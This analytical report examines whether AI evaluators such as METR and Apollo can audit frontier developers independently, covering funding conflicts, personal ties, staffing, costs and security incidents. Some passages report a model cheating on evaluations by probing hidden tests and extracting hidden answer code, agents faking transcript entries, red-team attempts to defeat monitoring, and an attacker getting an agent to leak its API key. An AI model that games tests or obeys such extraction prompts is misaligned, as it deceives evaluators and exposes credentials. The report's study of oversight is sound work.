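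Gujarat adopted the reforms statewide in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and J-PAL reports that plants pay a fixed price. The state apparently thought it could let the audited companies pay again as long as they couldn't choose the auditor or negotiate the price.

### How much of this applies to AI

The same pollution auditing firms behaved differently when their incentives changed, which is an uncomfortable lesson for AI evaluators. METR and Apollo both employ people who care about their work, but caring is weak protection against bad incentives. METR has said that its need for good relationships with companies affected how readily it disputed their redactions. That is far less serious than making up pollution readings, but it's the kind of small concession an auditor makes when it depends on the company it audits.

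Under its old rules, Gujarat certified auditors, limited repeat business and threatened to strike off cheats, but auditors still reported 29% of readings falsely. Illinois and Apollo both ban fees that depend on the result, but that may not be enough either while AI developers still choose their auditors.

Back-checks would be harder to apply to AI audits, which have no equivalent of a smokestack that someone else can measure ten days later. A second team could recheck facts, such as whether the company tested a model before releasing it or whether the deployment register was complete. Rechecking judgements would be much less useful. If two teams disagree about whether Anthropic has *plausibly* crossed a threshold, neither is necessarily wrong, and auditors offered a bonus for accuracy would mostly learn to guess what the second team would say. An accuracy bonus should therefore cover only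 factual findings.

Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, whereas only a few organisations can test an advanced model for scheming. Picking one at random would make little difference if only two qualify. A Gujarat auditor visited a plant for about three days a year, but an auditor of an AI company could spend months just learning how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complicated settings like this.

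One advantage of a small market is that reputation matters more. METR would lose most of its influence if it turned out to have gone easy on a company, whereas few people would hear about it if an obscure firm in Gujarat did the same. But Duflo and colleagues note that reputation hasn't reliably kept auditors honest in the United States, even in very concentrated markets.

The record is fairly reassuring on whether METR and Apollo go easy on the companies they depend on. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, and complained publicly about OpenAI's limits while still working with the company. METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence. But these examples show only that the evaluators sometimes displease companies. A reader can't see the criticisms they softened or left out, just as a reader of Gujarat's old audit reports couldn't see the real pollution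 levels. Back-checks on the evaluators' factual findings would provide better evidence than their critics or supporters have now.

### Other ways to pay

If a company can't choose its auditor, it can't respond to a harsh report by hiring a different one next time. A regulator could keep a list of qualified auditors and assign one to each developer for two or three years. This would protect Apollo's income, and it would help METR almost as much, since METR has no fee to lose but fears losing access. The developer should still be able to object for specific reasons, such as poor security. OpenAI, for example, would have good grounds to reject an auditor that Anthropic partly owned. An association of evaluators shouldn't make the assignments, because its members would be handing out work to one another. Illinois would have to amend its law to let a regulator assign auditors.

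Assignment doesn't settle where the money comes from. The state could charge every large developer a levy and pay the auditors from the proceeds. A developer couldn't then withhold its share after a bad report. Apollo would get steady, fixed fees, so it couldn't offer a cheap audit to win a customer for Watcher. METR would have to decide whether its ban on company money still made sense. The main reason for the ban would disappear if companies had no say in who received the money, and levy money would make METR less dependent on its donors. But a fixed fee rewards auditors for doing as little as possible, and setting it below the real cost could recreate Gujarat's old problem. A levy would therefore need some kind of back-check.

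Developers could set up a pooled fund without waiting for a law, but it would be weaker than a levy because they could leave it. If the six companies that signed the White House Accord contributed equally, each would provide about a sixth of the money, so a threat to withdraw would be serious. Apollo would still be better off than if it relied on the company it was evaluating. METR would gain less because it already receives money from philanthropic pools, and being able to say that it takes nothing from AI companies greatly helps its credibility.

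Governments could also pay. METR already has a contract with the European AI Office, and Apollo worked for the UK's institute in its first year. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly to avoid relying entirely on governments for technical expertise and speed. That is a good reason not to have officials do all the audits, but a government can pay for expertise it lacks. The bigger worry is that governments have their own interests. A government that wanted its national developers to win a race might not welcome a report that they should slow down. If the AI Office ever supplied most of METR's income, METR might hesitate to criticise how the office enforces its rules. Government work would make Apollo less dependent on developers' fees, but would not remove any conflict of interest created by its products.

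The most direct way to address the conflict of interest from selling products is to separate those sales from the audits. American law restricts the other services that financial auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Apollo could adopt a similar rule and refuse to evaluate any developer that buys Watcher. It would lose some customers among the leading developers, but could still sell to the many businesses that only use AI agents, a market it plans to enter. The rule should also cover recent customers, since a developer could otherwise cancel its subscription just before the audit. The scientific journal *PNAS*, for example, requires authors to consider competing interests from the previous 48 months, according to Bak-Coleman.

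Splitting Apollo into two companies would remove even more of the conflict of interest, but the investors funded Apollo for its products, so the evaluation business would have to rely on fees and philanthropy. A ban on auditing companies that buy Apollo's products would remove most of the conflict at a much lower cost, and Apollo could introduce it without anyone's permission.

METR has no products to separate, but it could separate its sources of model access by accepting free tokens only for evaluating a company's models and using donations to pay for the tokens it needs for other research. If that proved too expensive, it could publish each year the value of what each company gives it, so that readers could judge whether any one company was giving too much.

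## Can evaluators who worry about AI risk be accepted as neutral?

Even if METR refused all free tokens, it would still employ people with friends, spouses and former colleagues at the companies it reviews. Critics object to these ties and also to the outlook of evaluators like METR, whose stated mission is to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes with AI. The two objections concern opposite biases, since an evaluator who is too close to a company would tend to excuse it, while one who expects a catastrophe would tend to see signs of one.

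The two biases wouldn't necessarily cancel out. An evaluator could exaggerate the danger of AI in general and still trust the company where its friends work. Its reports would then describe AI as frightening and that company as unusually trustworthy, which would benefit the company.

### Friends, spouses and former colleagues

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives see the existing evaluators as too closely tied to the top companies. For example, one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Christiano also founded the organisation in which METR began. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR.

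A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. This means that the investigator wasn't examining a company that their spouse helped to oversee, but it is unclear when Christiano and OpenAI began discussing the seat. Nothing in Curi's account suggests that those discussions overlapped with the investigation, but METR could settle the question by publishing the dates.

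The ties go well beyond one marriage. Bak-Coleman points out that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs an evaluator called Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and also worked at Longview Philanthropy, one of the charities whose pooled funds support METR. Bak-Coleman's most awkward example is Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, contributed to the system card for GPT-4o, and later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating the same model. People might find it hard to criticise a model they had helped to assess earlier, even if they had no affection for OpenAI.

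AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models. This is a strong argument. In its pilot review of Anthropic, METR made its most important correction by asking how training had affected the model's written reasoning. Someone who has trained models is much more likely to think of that question than a career bank auditor.

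The need for expertise explains why the ties exist, but they could still bias evaluators. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to say that former employees have sold their shares or changed their views, and answers that the problem is the structure rather than anyone's intentions. That seems right about how the arrangement looks. It's less clear which way the ties bias evaluators, since someone who left a company after a bitter argument could easily be too hard on it.

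Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority. Stricter rules about personal ties wouldn't answer this objection, because it would still have that power even if nobody at METR knew anyone at Anthropic.

The White House's position is also hard to make sense of. The White House prefers to let the industry find ways to police itself, and one official told Curi that the companies have the most expertise. But if METR is too close to the companies to evaluate them, the companies must also be disqualified from evaluating themselves.

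The other candidates have problems too. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, but they would profit when the company they were reviewing did badly. A former Trump adviser proposed the celebrated programmer John Carmack. Carmack might well be independent, but one person can't interview a company's staff, read a year of approval emails and test whether its models can help someone make biological weapons.

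### The expectation of catastrophe

Members of the effective altruism movement use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and many of them think preventing an AI catastrophe is one of the best ways. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that top Trump administration figures began targeting the movement in mid-September 2026. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, reports that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. The following day, Curi wrote that critics had singled out some evaluators, including individuals at METR, for their close ties to the movement.

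The Trump administration accuses effective altruists of promoting AI "doom". Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, quotes critics who call the accusation a distraction from the public's growing concern about AI. The critics may be right about the administration's motives, but an evaluator could still be biased.

METR says openly that advanced AI could do both enormous good and enormous harm, that humanity could lose control of it, and that the world needs early warnings backed by evidence. Some of its money comes through charities linked to effective altruism. None of this makes its findings wrong. People expect health inspectors to care about food poisoning, and that concern doesn't invalidate their inspections.

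A health inspector, however, can put a thermometer in the chicken and compare the reading with a legal limit. METR often has to interpret ambiguous evidence, as it did with much of what Anthropic redacted in November. Two honest people could reach different conclusions from such evidence because one already expected AI progress to speed up dramatically.

An evaluator's mission also affects which questions it asks. METR focuses on loss of control, so someone who cares more about everyday software security won't learn much from its reports. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, complains that many evaluations don't measure how often models create software vulnerabilities or how much their answers vary.

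This would matter less in a compliance review, because most of the questions would come from the company's own framework. If the company has promised tests every three months, the reviewer has to check the dates whether or not they worry about extinction. A reviewer with METR's priorities might even be too lenient about a late test or a missing signature, because neither has much to do with catastrophe.

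### Does METR's record fit either charge?

METR has published several results that an organisation determined to alarm people might have left out. In a trial it published in July 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, although they believed afterwards that it had made them faster.

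That result is now out of date. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) presented newer data on AI speeding up software developers, and by November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The trial is still useful evidence about METR, because its design left little room for the researchers' opinions and its result made AI look less powerful than the developers believed.

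METR has since published other reassuring results. According to Longterm Wiki's copy of METR's research list, the organization concluded in November 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was unlikely to pose a significant catastrophic risk by improving itself or by replicating outside human control.

A year later, METR tested models on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account from MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist known for criticising AI hype, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

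METR's staff judged those AI-designed evaluations. Models that could design good evaluations would be closer to automating AI research, which is one of the things METR worries about most, so a wish to find danger could have affected the scores, though they showed no sign of it.

METR's reviews of Anthropic are harder to interpret. METR has repeatedly agreed with the company that the risk from its models was low. A reviewer determined to find danger would be unlikely to do that, but one friendly to Anthropic would. METR has also criticised Anthropic's evidence, most severely in May 2026, when METR (2026) said that a section of a risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. A friendly reviewer would probably have been gentler, but one who expected a catastrophe might have written the same thing. A hostile reader can therefore always attribute METR's agreement to friendliness and its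 criticism to fear of AI.

A single finding can also support both sides. The 2025 trial made AI look less powerful, and it showed that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In its May review, METR cited its own earlier research on this kind of problem, probably including that trial, when it objected to Anthropic's survey of its staff. The objection helped to undermine an argument that AI was safe.

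Randomised trials and checks of dates against records are more convincing evidence of fairness than an even mix of good and bad verdicts, because an evaluator could produce that mix by being unfair in both directions.

### METR's rules and an accountant's

Accountants who audit American public companies must follow detailed rules on independence. These rules come from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, from the profession's own standards, and from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Illinois won't apply all of these rules to AI auditors, but it will require them to follow generally accepted auditing standards, under which auditors must also be independent.

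| Situation | Rule for the accountant | METR's policy or practice |
|---|---|---|
| General test | The firm fails if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that it couldn't judge impartially | Staff ask whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would have materially less trust in the assessment |
| A team member's spouse is on the client's board | The firm isn't independent if the spouse held the seat during the period audited | METR mitigates conflicts where possible and discloses the rest |
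| A team member discusses a job with the client | They must tell the firm and leave the audit until they have turned the job down or stopped seeking it | In November, METR disclosed the talks and a colleague reviewed the person's work |
| A team member used to work for the client | They can't work on an audit of any period when they were employed there | A former OpenAI employee contributed to a report covering OpenAI |
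| A team member leaves for a senior finance job at the client | The firm generally can't audit the client until a year has passed | The general commitment to mitigate or disclose conflicts applies |
| The same person leads the audit year after year | They must step down after five years and stay away for another five | METR published its first review of Anthropic in October 2025 |
| A team member has a friend at the client | No specific ban, but the general test applies | The general test applies |

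The two general tests are very similar and differ mainly in what happens when someone fails. An accounting firm usually can't fix a banned relationship by disclosing it to investors. It has to end the relationship or give up the audit, and if it does neither, the SEC can refuse to accept the audit. METR applies its own test, and if it can't remove a conflict, it can publish the report with a disclosure.

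The accountants' specific rule on spouses wouldn't have disqualified METR if Christiano joined the foundation's board after the investigation. But the investigator would have to stay off any later review covering Christiano's time on the board, assuming that a seat there counts as a seat at OpenAI.

On the job talks, METR would have done worse under accounting rules. An accountant in the same position would have had to leave the team while considering the job, even with a colleague ready to check their work. Bak-Coleman notes that under AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, evaluators only have to say whether staff *simultaneously* work for the company, so METR could truthfully answer "no". METR disclosed the talks anyway, which was more than the standard required but less than an accountant would have had to do.

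Tom Cunningham, the former OpenAI employee, worked on the evaluations and infrastructure for METR's *Frontier Risk Report*. Bak-Coleman objects that the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention this recent employment. But the accountants' rule depends on the period under review, and the report covered only four weeks. If Cunningham had left OpenAI before those weeks began, an accounting firm could have used someone in the same position.

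The rule would be much stricter for a compliance review covering a whole year. For example, the person who moved from Anthropic to METR in 2026 couldn't help review whether Anthropic had kept its promises that year. This restriction is sensible because they might otherwise have to judge decisions they had taken part in. They could still explain how Anthropic's systems worked, just as any former employee could answer an auditor's questions.

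AEF-1 has bigger gaps when it comes to family ties. Bak-Coleman imagines a brother and sister who start an AI company together. The brother gives his sister his shares, leaves the company and sets up an evaluator. While he is evaluating the company, she offers him a job at four times his salary, and he writes a favourable report and accepts. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on AEF-1's checklist would catch any of this. The example is contrived, but a checklist should be able to catch a case like it.

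### Being fair and looking fair

An evaluator has *actual bias* if something has swayed their judgement, and *apparent bias* if a reasonable outsider who knew the facts would suspect that it had. Institutions outside AI often guard against both. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025) requires staff to avoid or mitigate "real or perceived" financial conflicts. UKRI, which distributes public research money in Britain, uses the same phrase in its *Declaration of interests guidance for assessors reviewers and panellists*, and won't invite an assessor to judge an application if it knows they have a conflict.

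Appearances matter a lot in an audit because its readers can't see the evidence. If Christiano's spouse investigated OpenAI fairly, OpenAI's staff might know it from watching the work, but the public couldn't tell. But an evaluator with no connections to the industry and no experience of testing models could look neutral and still approve a worthless capability test, so a company that wanted an easy review might prefer that evaluator.

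*Recusal*, or keeping a person off work where they have a conflict of interest, deals with both problems when only one person has the conflict. It is the obvious remedy when a reviewer is married to someone at the company, but friendships are harder to handle. UKRI's *Conflicts of interests* covers close friends as well as spouses and relatives, but in a field this small, excluding everyone with a close friend at the company might rule out most of the people who could do the job. A narrower rule would exclude only close friends of the people whose decisions are under review. A reviewer could then have a close friend in Anthropic's sales department, but not one who had approved the release of a model.

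Recusal doesn't help when a whole organisation shares an outlook. METR could take one researcher who is worried about AI risk off a review, but the replacement would probably be worried too.

*Cooling-off periods* are mainly meant for evaluators who hope to work for the companies they review. An evaluator who can't join a company for a year after reviewing it has less reason to please its managers, and readers have less reason to suspect bias. But many people in this field move between companies and nonprofits, and some might refuse to work at METR if they then had to wait a year before taking a job at Anthropic. METR could limit the rule to people who lead reviews or decide what goes in the report. It could also take people off a review as soon as they begin job talks with the company.

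Assigning former employees to review other companies does not always remove their conflicts of interest. Someone who has just left Anthropic has an obvious conflict in reviewing Anthropic, but if they still own Anthropic shares or hope to return, they also have a conflict in reviewing a competitor such as OpenAI.

The best remedy for a shared outlook is to use several evaluators with different outlooks. Anthropic has made a start by working with SecureBio and Accenture as well as METR. If METR and Accenture both found that Anthropic had broken a promise, it would be hard to attribute the finding to effective altruism. Accenture has its own reasons to want good relations with a large AI company, but they differ from METR's, so the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. METR and Transluce would be a less convincing pair because they have people in common.

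Publishing evidence helps because readers can look for bias in the work itself instead of guessing at it from someone's friendships. Cotra argues that evidence about risk should be public so that safety standards don't have to rest on opaque judgement. But companies will keep some evidence secret. Much of what METR had to leave out in November could be interpreted in more than one way, so an evaluator's outlook could have had the most influence where readers couldn't check.

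Anthropic could reduce this problem without publishing anything more. It could show the same private evidence to someone who doubts that AI is about to transform its own development, under the same confidentiality terms as METR, and let them publish their own estimate of how much research has sped up. If the sceptic's estimate was also near two, METR's fears would no longer plausibly explain its result. Readers would learn from an estimate of 1.3 that the number depended heavily on who interpreted the evidence.

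## Do the evaluators have the staff and money for recurring audits?

Having several evaluators with different outlooks examine each developer would take many people, and METR and Apollo are small. METR had 35 staff in the summer of 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report. In November, METR's website listed 27 technical staff and six operations staff, besides its leadership and policy teams. METR could now afford to pay a team of auditors, but it would have to hire many more people or give up much of its other work.

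### What METR and Apollo have

In late 2025, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) asked donors for about $5 million for each of its three main areas of work in 2026, or $15 million in total. By mid-August 2026, METR had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months.

The best-paid job METR was advertising in August offered up to $503,000 a year. Adding about 30% for benefits and other costs gives roughly $650,000. Even if all 35 staff cost that much, $71 million would pay them for about three years, and most presumably cost less. But METR also plans to spend the money on research, investigations of AI incidents and other projects.

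METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in May that METR and similar organisations felt "woefully under-resourced" and were struggling to build benchmarks fast enough, respond to developers' safety claims and run all the assessments that companies and governments wanted (quoted in haggstrom, 2026, *The situation we are in*). By August, Barnes had told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed but was limited by the supply of qualified people. Ideally, Barnes would make the team many times larger.

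Apollo's resources are harder to judge. As a private company, it doesn't have to publish its accounts the way an American charity does. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* describes a company with a new office in San Francisco and staff working on science, monitoring, governance and security, but gives no headcount or budget. At the end of 2024, Apollo was still telling donors in its *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024) that it had room for more funding. It has since raised money from investors and may raise more, as it has advertised on Jobera for someone to handle the legal side of "equity financings (including venture capital investments)".

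### How many people would audits need?

Suppose a compliance review takes six evaluators three months, and five developers each need two reviews a year. That comes to 6 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 180 person-months a year, or 15 people working full-time.

The assumed team size and review length are close to what evaluators already use. METR has six people at Anthropic and spent eleven weeks there assessing how fast research was accelerating. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI uses six people for four months. Ten reviews of that size would take 20 people working for a year.

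The number of developers and the frequency make a much bigger difference.

| Developers | Once a year | Twice a year | Four times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 7.5 people | 15 people | 30 people |
| Six, as in the White House Accord | 9 people | 18 people | 36 people |
| Twelve, as in METR's comparison of frameworks | 18 people | 36 people | 72 people |

Four reviews of three months each would fill the year, so the last column also shows the staff needed to keep a permanent team of six at every developer. METR doesn't currently have enough technical staff to do that, even for five developers. It could supply the 7.5 people needed to review five developers once a year, the frequency Illinois will require, but they would be more than a quarter of its technical staff.

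These figures are probably too low. Staff take holidays, train new colleagues and write up their last report, so each person might have only ten months a year for reviews. That would raise the estimate from 15 people to 18.

A team of six may also be too small. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because nobody else can audit that role (Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). This seems too strict for a compliance review, since an auditor can check whether a manager signed a report without being able to do the manager's job. But a review of training, security, monitoring and biological risk could easily need ten people, which would raise the estimate to 25.

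Evaluators also need enough staff for their busiest months, which can require more people than the yearly average suggests. If five developers all wanted their reviews in the same three months, the evaluators would need 30 people at once, even if half of them had nothing to audit for the rest of the year. This might well happen if the developers share a legal deadline. Regulators could spread the work out by giving each developer a different month.

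### How much would the AI cost?

Three people spent six days at OpenAI doing the on-site work for METR's Hugging Face investigation. At $650,000 a year each, their time there would have cost about $50,000. The AI they used to analyse agents' transcripts cost about $400,000, according to METR's October 2026 proposal for alignment assessments. In the same proposal, METR estimated that a rigorous two-month investigation would cost over $10 million.

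OpenAI covered the $400,000 with free credits but didn't pay METR for the investigation, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

At the daily rate of the six-day investigation, two months of working days would cost about $2.8 million, and a few people's salaries for two months would make up very little of $10 million. METR must therefore have had something much more thorough in mind for that amount.

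The estimates below show what recurring reviews of five developers might cost if each review takes 18 person-months. The lower estimates assume the same amount of AI use as during the six days at OpenAI, and the higher ones assume $10 million worth.

| Reviews per year | Staff | Model usage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five, with light use of AI | $5 million | $2 million | $7 million |
| Ten, with light use of AI | $10 million | $4 million | $14 million |
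| Five, with heavy use of AI | $5 million | $50 million | $55 million |
| Ten, with heavy use of AI | $10 million | $100 million | $110 million |

If METR spent its $71 million on nothing else, the money would cover the costs in the second row for about five years, but those in the last row for less than eight months. Staff costs come to about $1 million a review, close to what Brundage and colleagues estimated for an audit with moderate assurance.

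Most compliance reviews should fall toward the low end of the cost range. Checking a deployment register against approval emails involves much less reading than the very long transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation. But checking a claim that no model has schemed during internal use could be extremely expensive, because the evidence is everything the models have done.

Free credits would let METR afford even the expensive reviews, but a company that provides them can also decide when they run out. A reviewer that depends on these credits and the company should agree on a minimum amount before the review starts. Otherwise, the reviewer might run out just as it finds evidence worth investigating further.

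### Competing with the laboratories for staff

METR's *Careers* page says its base salaries are "competitive with top AI labs", but the labs can offer more than a base salary. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff cost it over $100,000 per person per month. That is at least $1.2 million a year, more than twice the highest salary METR was advertising in August. The comparison isn't exact, since a company's cost per employee usually includes more than pay. Still, as a nonprofit, METR has no shares to give its staff, whereas Apollo can now offer a stake in the business.

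METR has had some success in hiring anyway. Between March and June 2026, it hired researchers from leading PhD programmes, an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of another nonprofit, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). It also gave full-time jobs to some of its best infrastructure contractors. By November, METR's staff list included Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

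The accountants' rule on former employees would make the shortage worse, because METR would need someone else to review the company a new recruit had just left. METR would also need spare staff to rotate its teams. Chiodo warns that auditors who have a desk at a company and go to its Friday drinks may start to find criticism awkward, and the simplest remedy is to send different people next time.

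Gyges argues that METR doesn't have enough staff to be a meaningful check on Anthropic. This seems too pessimistic for one yearly review of one company, since 18 person-months is well within METR's means. The criticism is much stronger if METR is supposed to watch Anthropic all year, do the same at OpenAI and keep up its research.

### Keeping up with new models

METR's staff are already busy. In 2026, METR reviewed four of Anthropic's risk assessments, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before release, and twice spent three weeks trying to defeat companies' monitoring systems. It also produced the *Frontier Risk Report* and investigated the Hugging Face attack.

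Tests also become too easy as models improve. METR had added longer tasks to the set it uses to estimate time horizons, but by February 2026 the best models could do nearly all of them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), and its researchers had to start designing harder ones. Eleven people contributed to the update that Kinniment and colleagues published in November, including eight of the 27 technical staff on METR's website. They may not have worked on it full-time, but they are the kind of people needed to review a developer's capability tests.

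New models also make audits go out of date sooner. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by almost 80% during a three-month review. A finding that a company's March model was too weak to be dangerous may then be of little use in judging its June model, although a finding that the company broke its rules in March will still be true. Auditors could therefore review procedures once a year, but would have to look at capabilities more often.

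### METR's security incidents

Every company that METR audits gives it more secrets to protect. An attacker who broke into METR might get confidential information about several rival developers at once, and perhaps access to their unreleased models.

METR already had fairly elaborate protections for confidential information at the start of 2026. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the people working with the most sensitive information can see it. Staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when talking to colleagues who know whose model it is. Most systems accept logins only from approved devices. New employees practise answering awkward questions. Outside experts help METR test its security at least once a year.

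METR also had a SOC 2 Type I certification, meaning an outside auditor had examined the design of its security controls at one point in time. A Type II audit also examines whether the controls work over a period of months. When auditing a developer, METR would likewise have to distinguish between how controls are designed and whether they work over time.

In March 2026, a month after METR described these protections, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had used AI to write the app that controlled them, and a flaw in the app silently switched off its login check, leaving the system open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and told an agent to reveal its API key, the password that let it use a developer's models.

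METR (2026) explained in August that the attacker used the key for three weeks and consumed credits worth about $600,000, 50% more than METR used in the Hugging Face investigation. METR's staff didn't notice because they were used to enormous usage and strange error messages. The credits were free, so METR received no bill that might have alerted them, and it couldn't set a spending limit on the key. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* points out that METR didn't lose this amount in cash. The key gave access only to public models.

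The second incident could have been more serious. In early May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to get access to advanced models. The hackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sent staff phishing messages. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left unpublished data accessible through its public website. The website's database was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but someone had included sensitive model data by mistake.

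An independent security researcher found and reported this flaw, and METR paid them a reward. The hackers had probed the same part of the website, but METR found no evidence that they had discovered the flaw or read any private data.

In response to both incidents, METR hired a security lead, planned to hire a full-time security engineer, and separated its public website from its internal systems. It also set up alerts for unusual use of its keys and now reviews any app that a researcher wants to make public. These changes are sensible, but they increase the number of staff METR needs before it can audit anyone.

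Security restrictions also make it harder to share staff between audits. If only the people assigned to a model may see its outputs, METR can't easily move someone from an Anthropic audit to an OpenAI audit for a busy fortnight. During the May attack, METR temporarily cut off its staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated. If it had been auditing five companies at the time, all five audits might have had to stop.

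### How to audit with fewer people

AI can do some of an auditor's reading. It is well suited to comparing dates and version numbers across thousands of records, because a person can check the answers. If this cut the average review from three months to two, the original estimate of 15 people would fall to ten. METR has also released Hawk, its system for running large numbers of model tests, so other evaluators don't have to build their own.

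Judgement is harder to automate. Newsroom America reported that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and METR caught its analysis agents making mistakes in the Hugging Face investigation. Auditors would also have to choose whose AI to use. A company might object to sending its secrets to a competitor's model, and readers might object to OpenAI's model checking OpenAI. An auditor could avoid both objections by running a model with public weights on secure machines.

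Sampling saves work whether people or AI do the reading. Chiodo thinks giving an auditor a million documents is about as useful as giving them none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. A random sample at least makes the documents manageable. About 7% of the transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation contained entries that agents had faked, so a random sample of 100 would almost certainly include at least one such transcript. If only one transcript in a thousand contained a fake, the same sample would have less than a 10% chance of including one. Auditors can therefore use sampling to find out whether a company routinely skips its own approvals, but they need targeted searches and interviews to find a single serious breach.

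Regular company-wide reviews, modeled on METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), would be easier to plan than reviews tied to model releases. The first review would probably take longest, since the auditor has to learn how the company works and agree on what its promises mean. If the second review each year took one month instead of three, five developers would need ten full-time people instead of 15.

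A lighter check might be enough between full reviews. Jurkovic and colleagues needed only three contributors for what they called a "relatively lightweight" review, based entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report. Such a review can reveal a weak argument or a promise the company dropped without announcing it, but it shouldn't replace the yearly audit because it can't establish that the company's account is true.

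New money would help most if evaluators spent it early, on people who aren't yet ready to lead an audit. METR could pair experienced auditors with its own researchers so that each learns the other's job on a real review. To add 15 people before the Illinois audits begin in January 2028, it would need to hire slightly more than one a month. That is a lot for an organisation of 35, but METR has the money to try. Apollo is also hiring across many roles, though investors backed it mainly for its products. Accenture is investing in its own evaluation work.

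If the evaluators can't grow fast enough, someone will have to decide which developers go without a review. More developers could also use the EU Code's exemption for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator.

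## Would auditing crowd out research?

METR could hire everyone an audit programme needs and still do less research, because auditing and research call for different habits. An auditor sets the criteria before starting, follows the same procedure each time and gives a firm answer, so that the company can't complain that the criteria changed and readers can compare results from year to year. A researcher should change the question if it proves to be a bad one halfway through, and may have to report that the answer is still unknown.

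METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how these habits conflict. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task the model put exploits into its trial submissions to learn about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR thinks the wording of its prompts can also affect how often models cheat. A researcher would want to try new prompts and perhaps a new scoring rule, but an auditor who changed either would lose the comparison with earlier models. METR published results under several scoring rules and didn't put much trust in any of them. That was good science, but a regulator who needed a yes or no couldn't have done much with it.

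### How METR's priorities have changed

In its early years, METR worked mostly on methods for measuring what AI agents could do and, by its own account, on the approach behind safety frameworks. In 2024, when it declined to be called an auditor, it still hoped that others would do much of the testing.

By late 2025, METR wanted to assess the companies itself. In its progress report for September to November, METR added risk assessment to its areas of work, alongside capabilities and monitoring. It said its evaluation of GPT-5 had inspired the change. It also planned to begin work in 2026 on *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

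When METR announced new funding in August 2026, it listed risk assessments and incident investigations among its "ambitious projects", along with studying what agents can do and tracking how far AI is improving itself. It has since published detailed recommendations for assessing a developer's internal incidents, whether the developer's agents could do serious harm without getting caught, and how much AI is speeding up the developer's research. Other evaluators could use these methods, but METR presents them as a proposal for developers to work with METR.

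None of these lists includes checking whether a company kept its promises. METR says its mission is to "discover and publish evidence", which fits a risk assessment better than a compliance review. But Dario Amodei's September pledge, which Gyges quotes, apparently gives the same embedded evaluators both jobs.

### Cotra's case for evidence first

Cotra, writing in a personal capacity on 25 September, thinks talk of verifying and auditing is premature. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. The risk is hard to limit confidently even a few months ahead, because AI might suddenly speed up its own development. The companies' claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and no company's public claims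 cover all the important questions.

Cotra eventually wants shared technical standards for the whole industry, including internationally. To write them, people would need to know how great the danger is now, what each company is doing about it and how well that works. Cotra therefore wants outsiders to put most of their effort into producing evidence. They would form hypotheses about the risk, find creative ways to test them and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators not to lie, but could make the difficult judgements themselves.

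Publishing the evidence would help companies learn from one another. Competitors find it legally and socially difficult to share details in private, so their researchers read each other's public reports, which usually leave out the practical details. Publication would also bring in outside scientists, who would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have less to gain than employees from going faster, so they might balance safety and speed differently. Readers could also tell which evaluators were good, and a company would find it harder to get away with choosing a friendly one.

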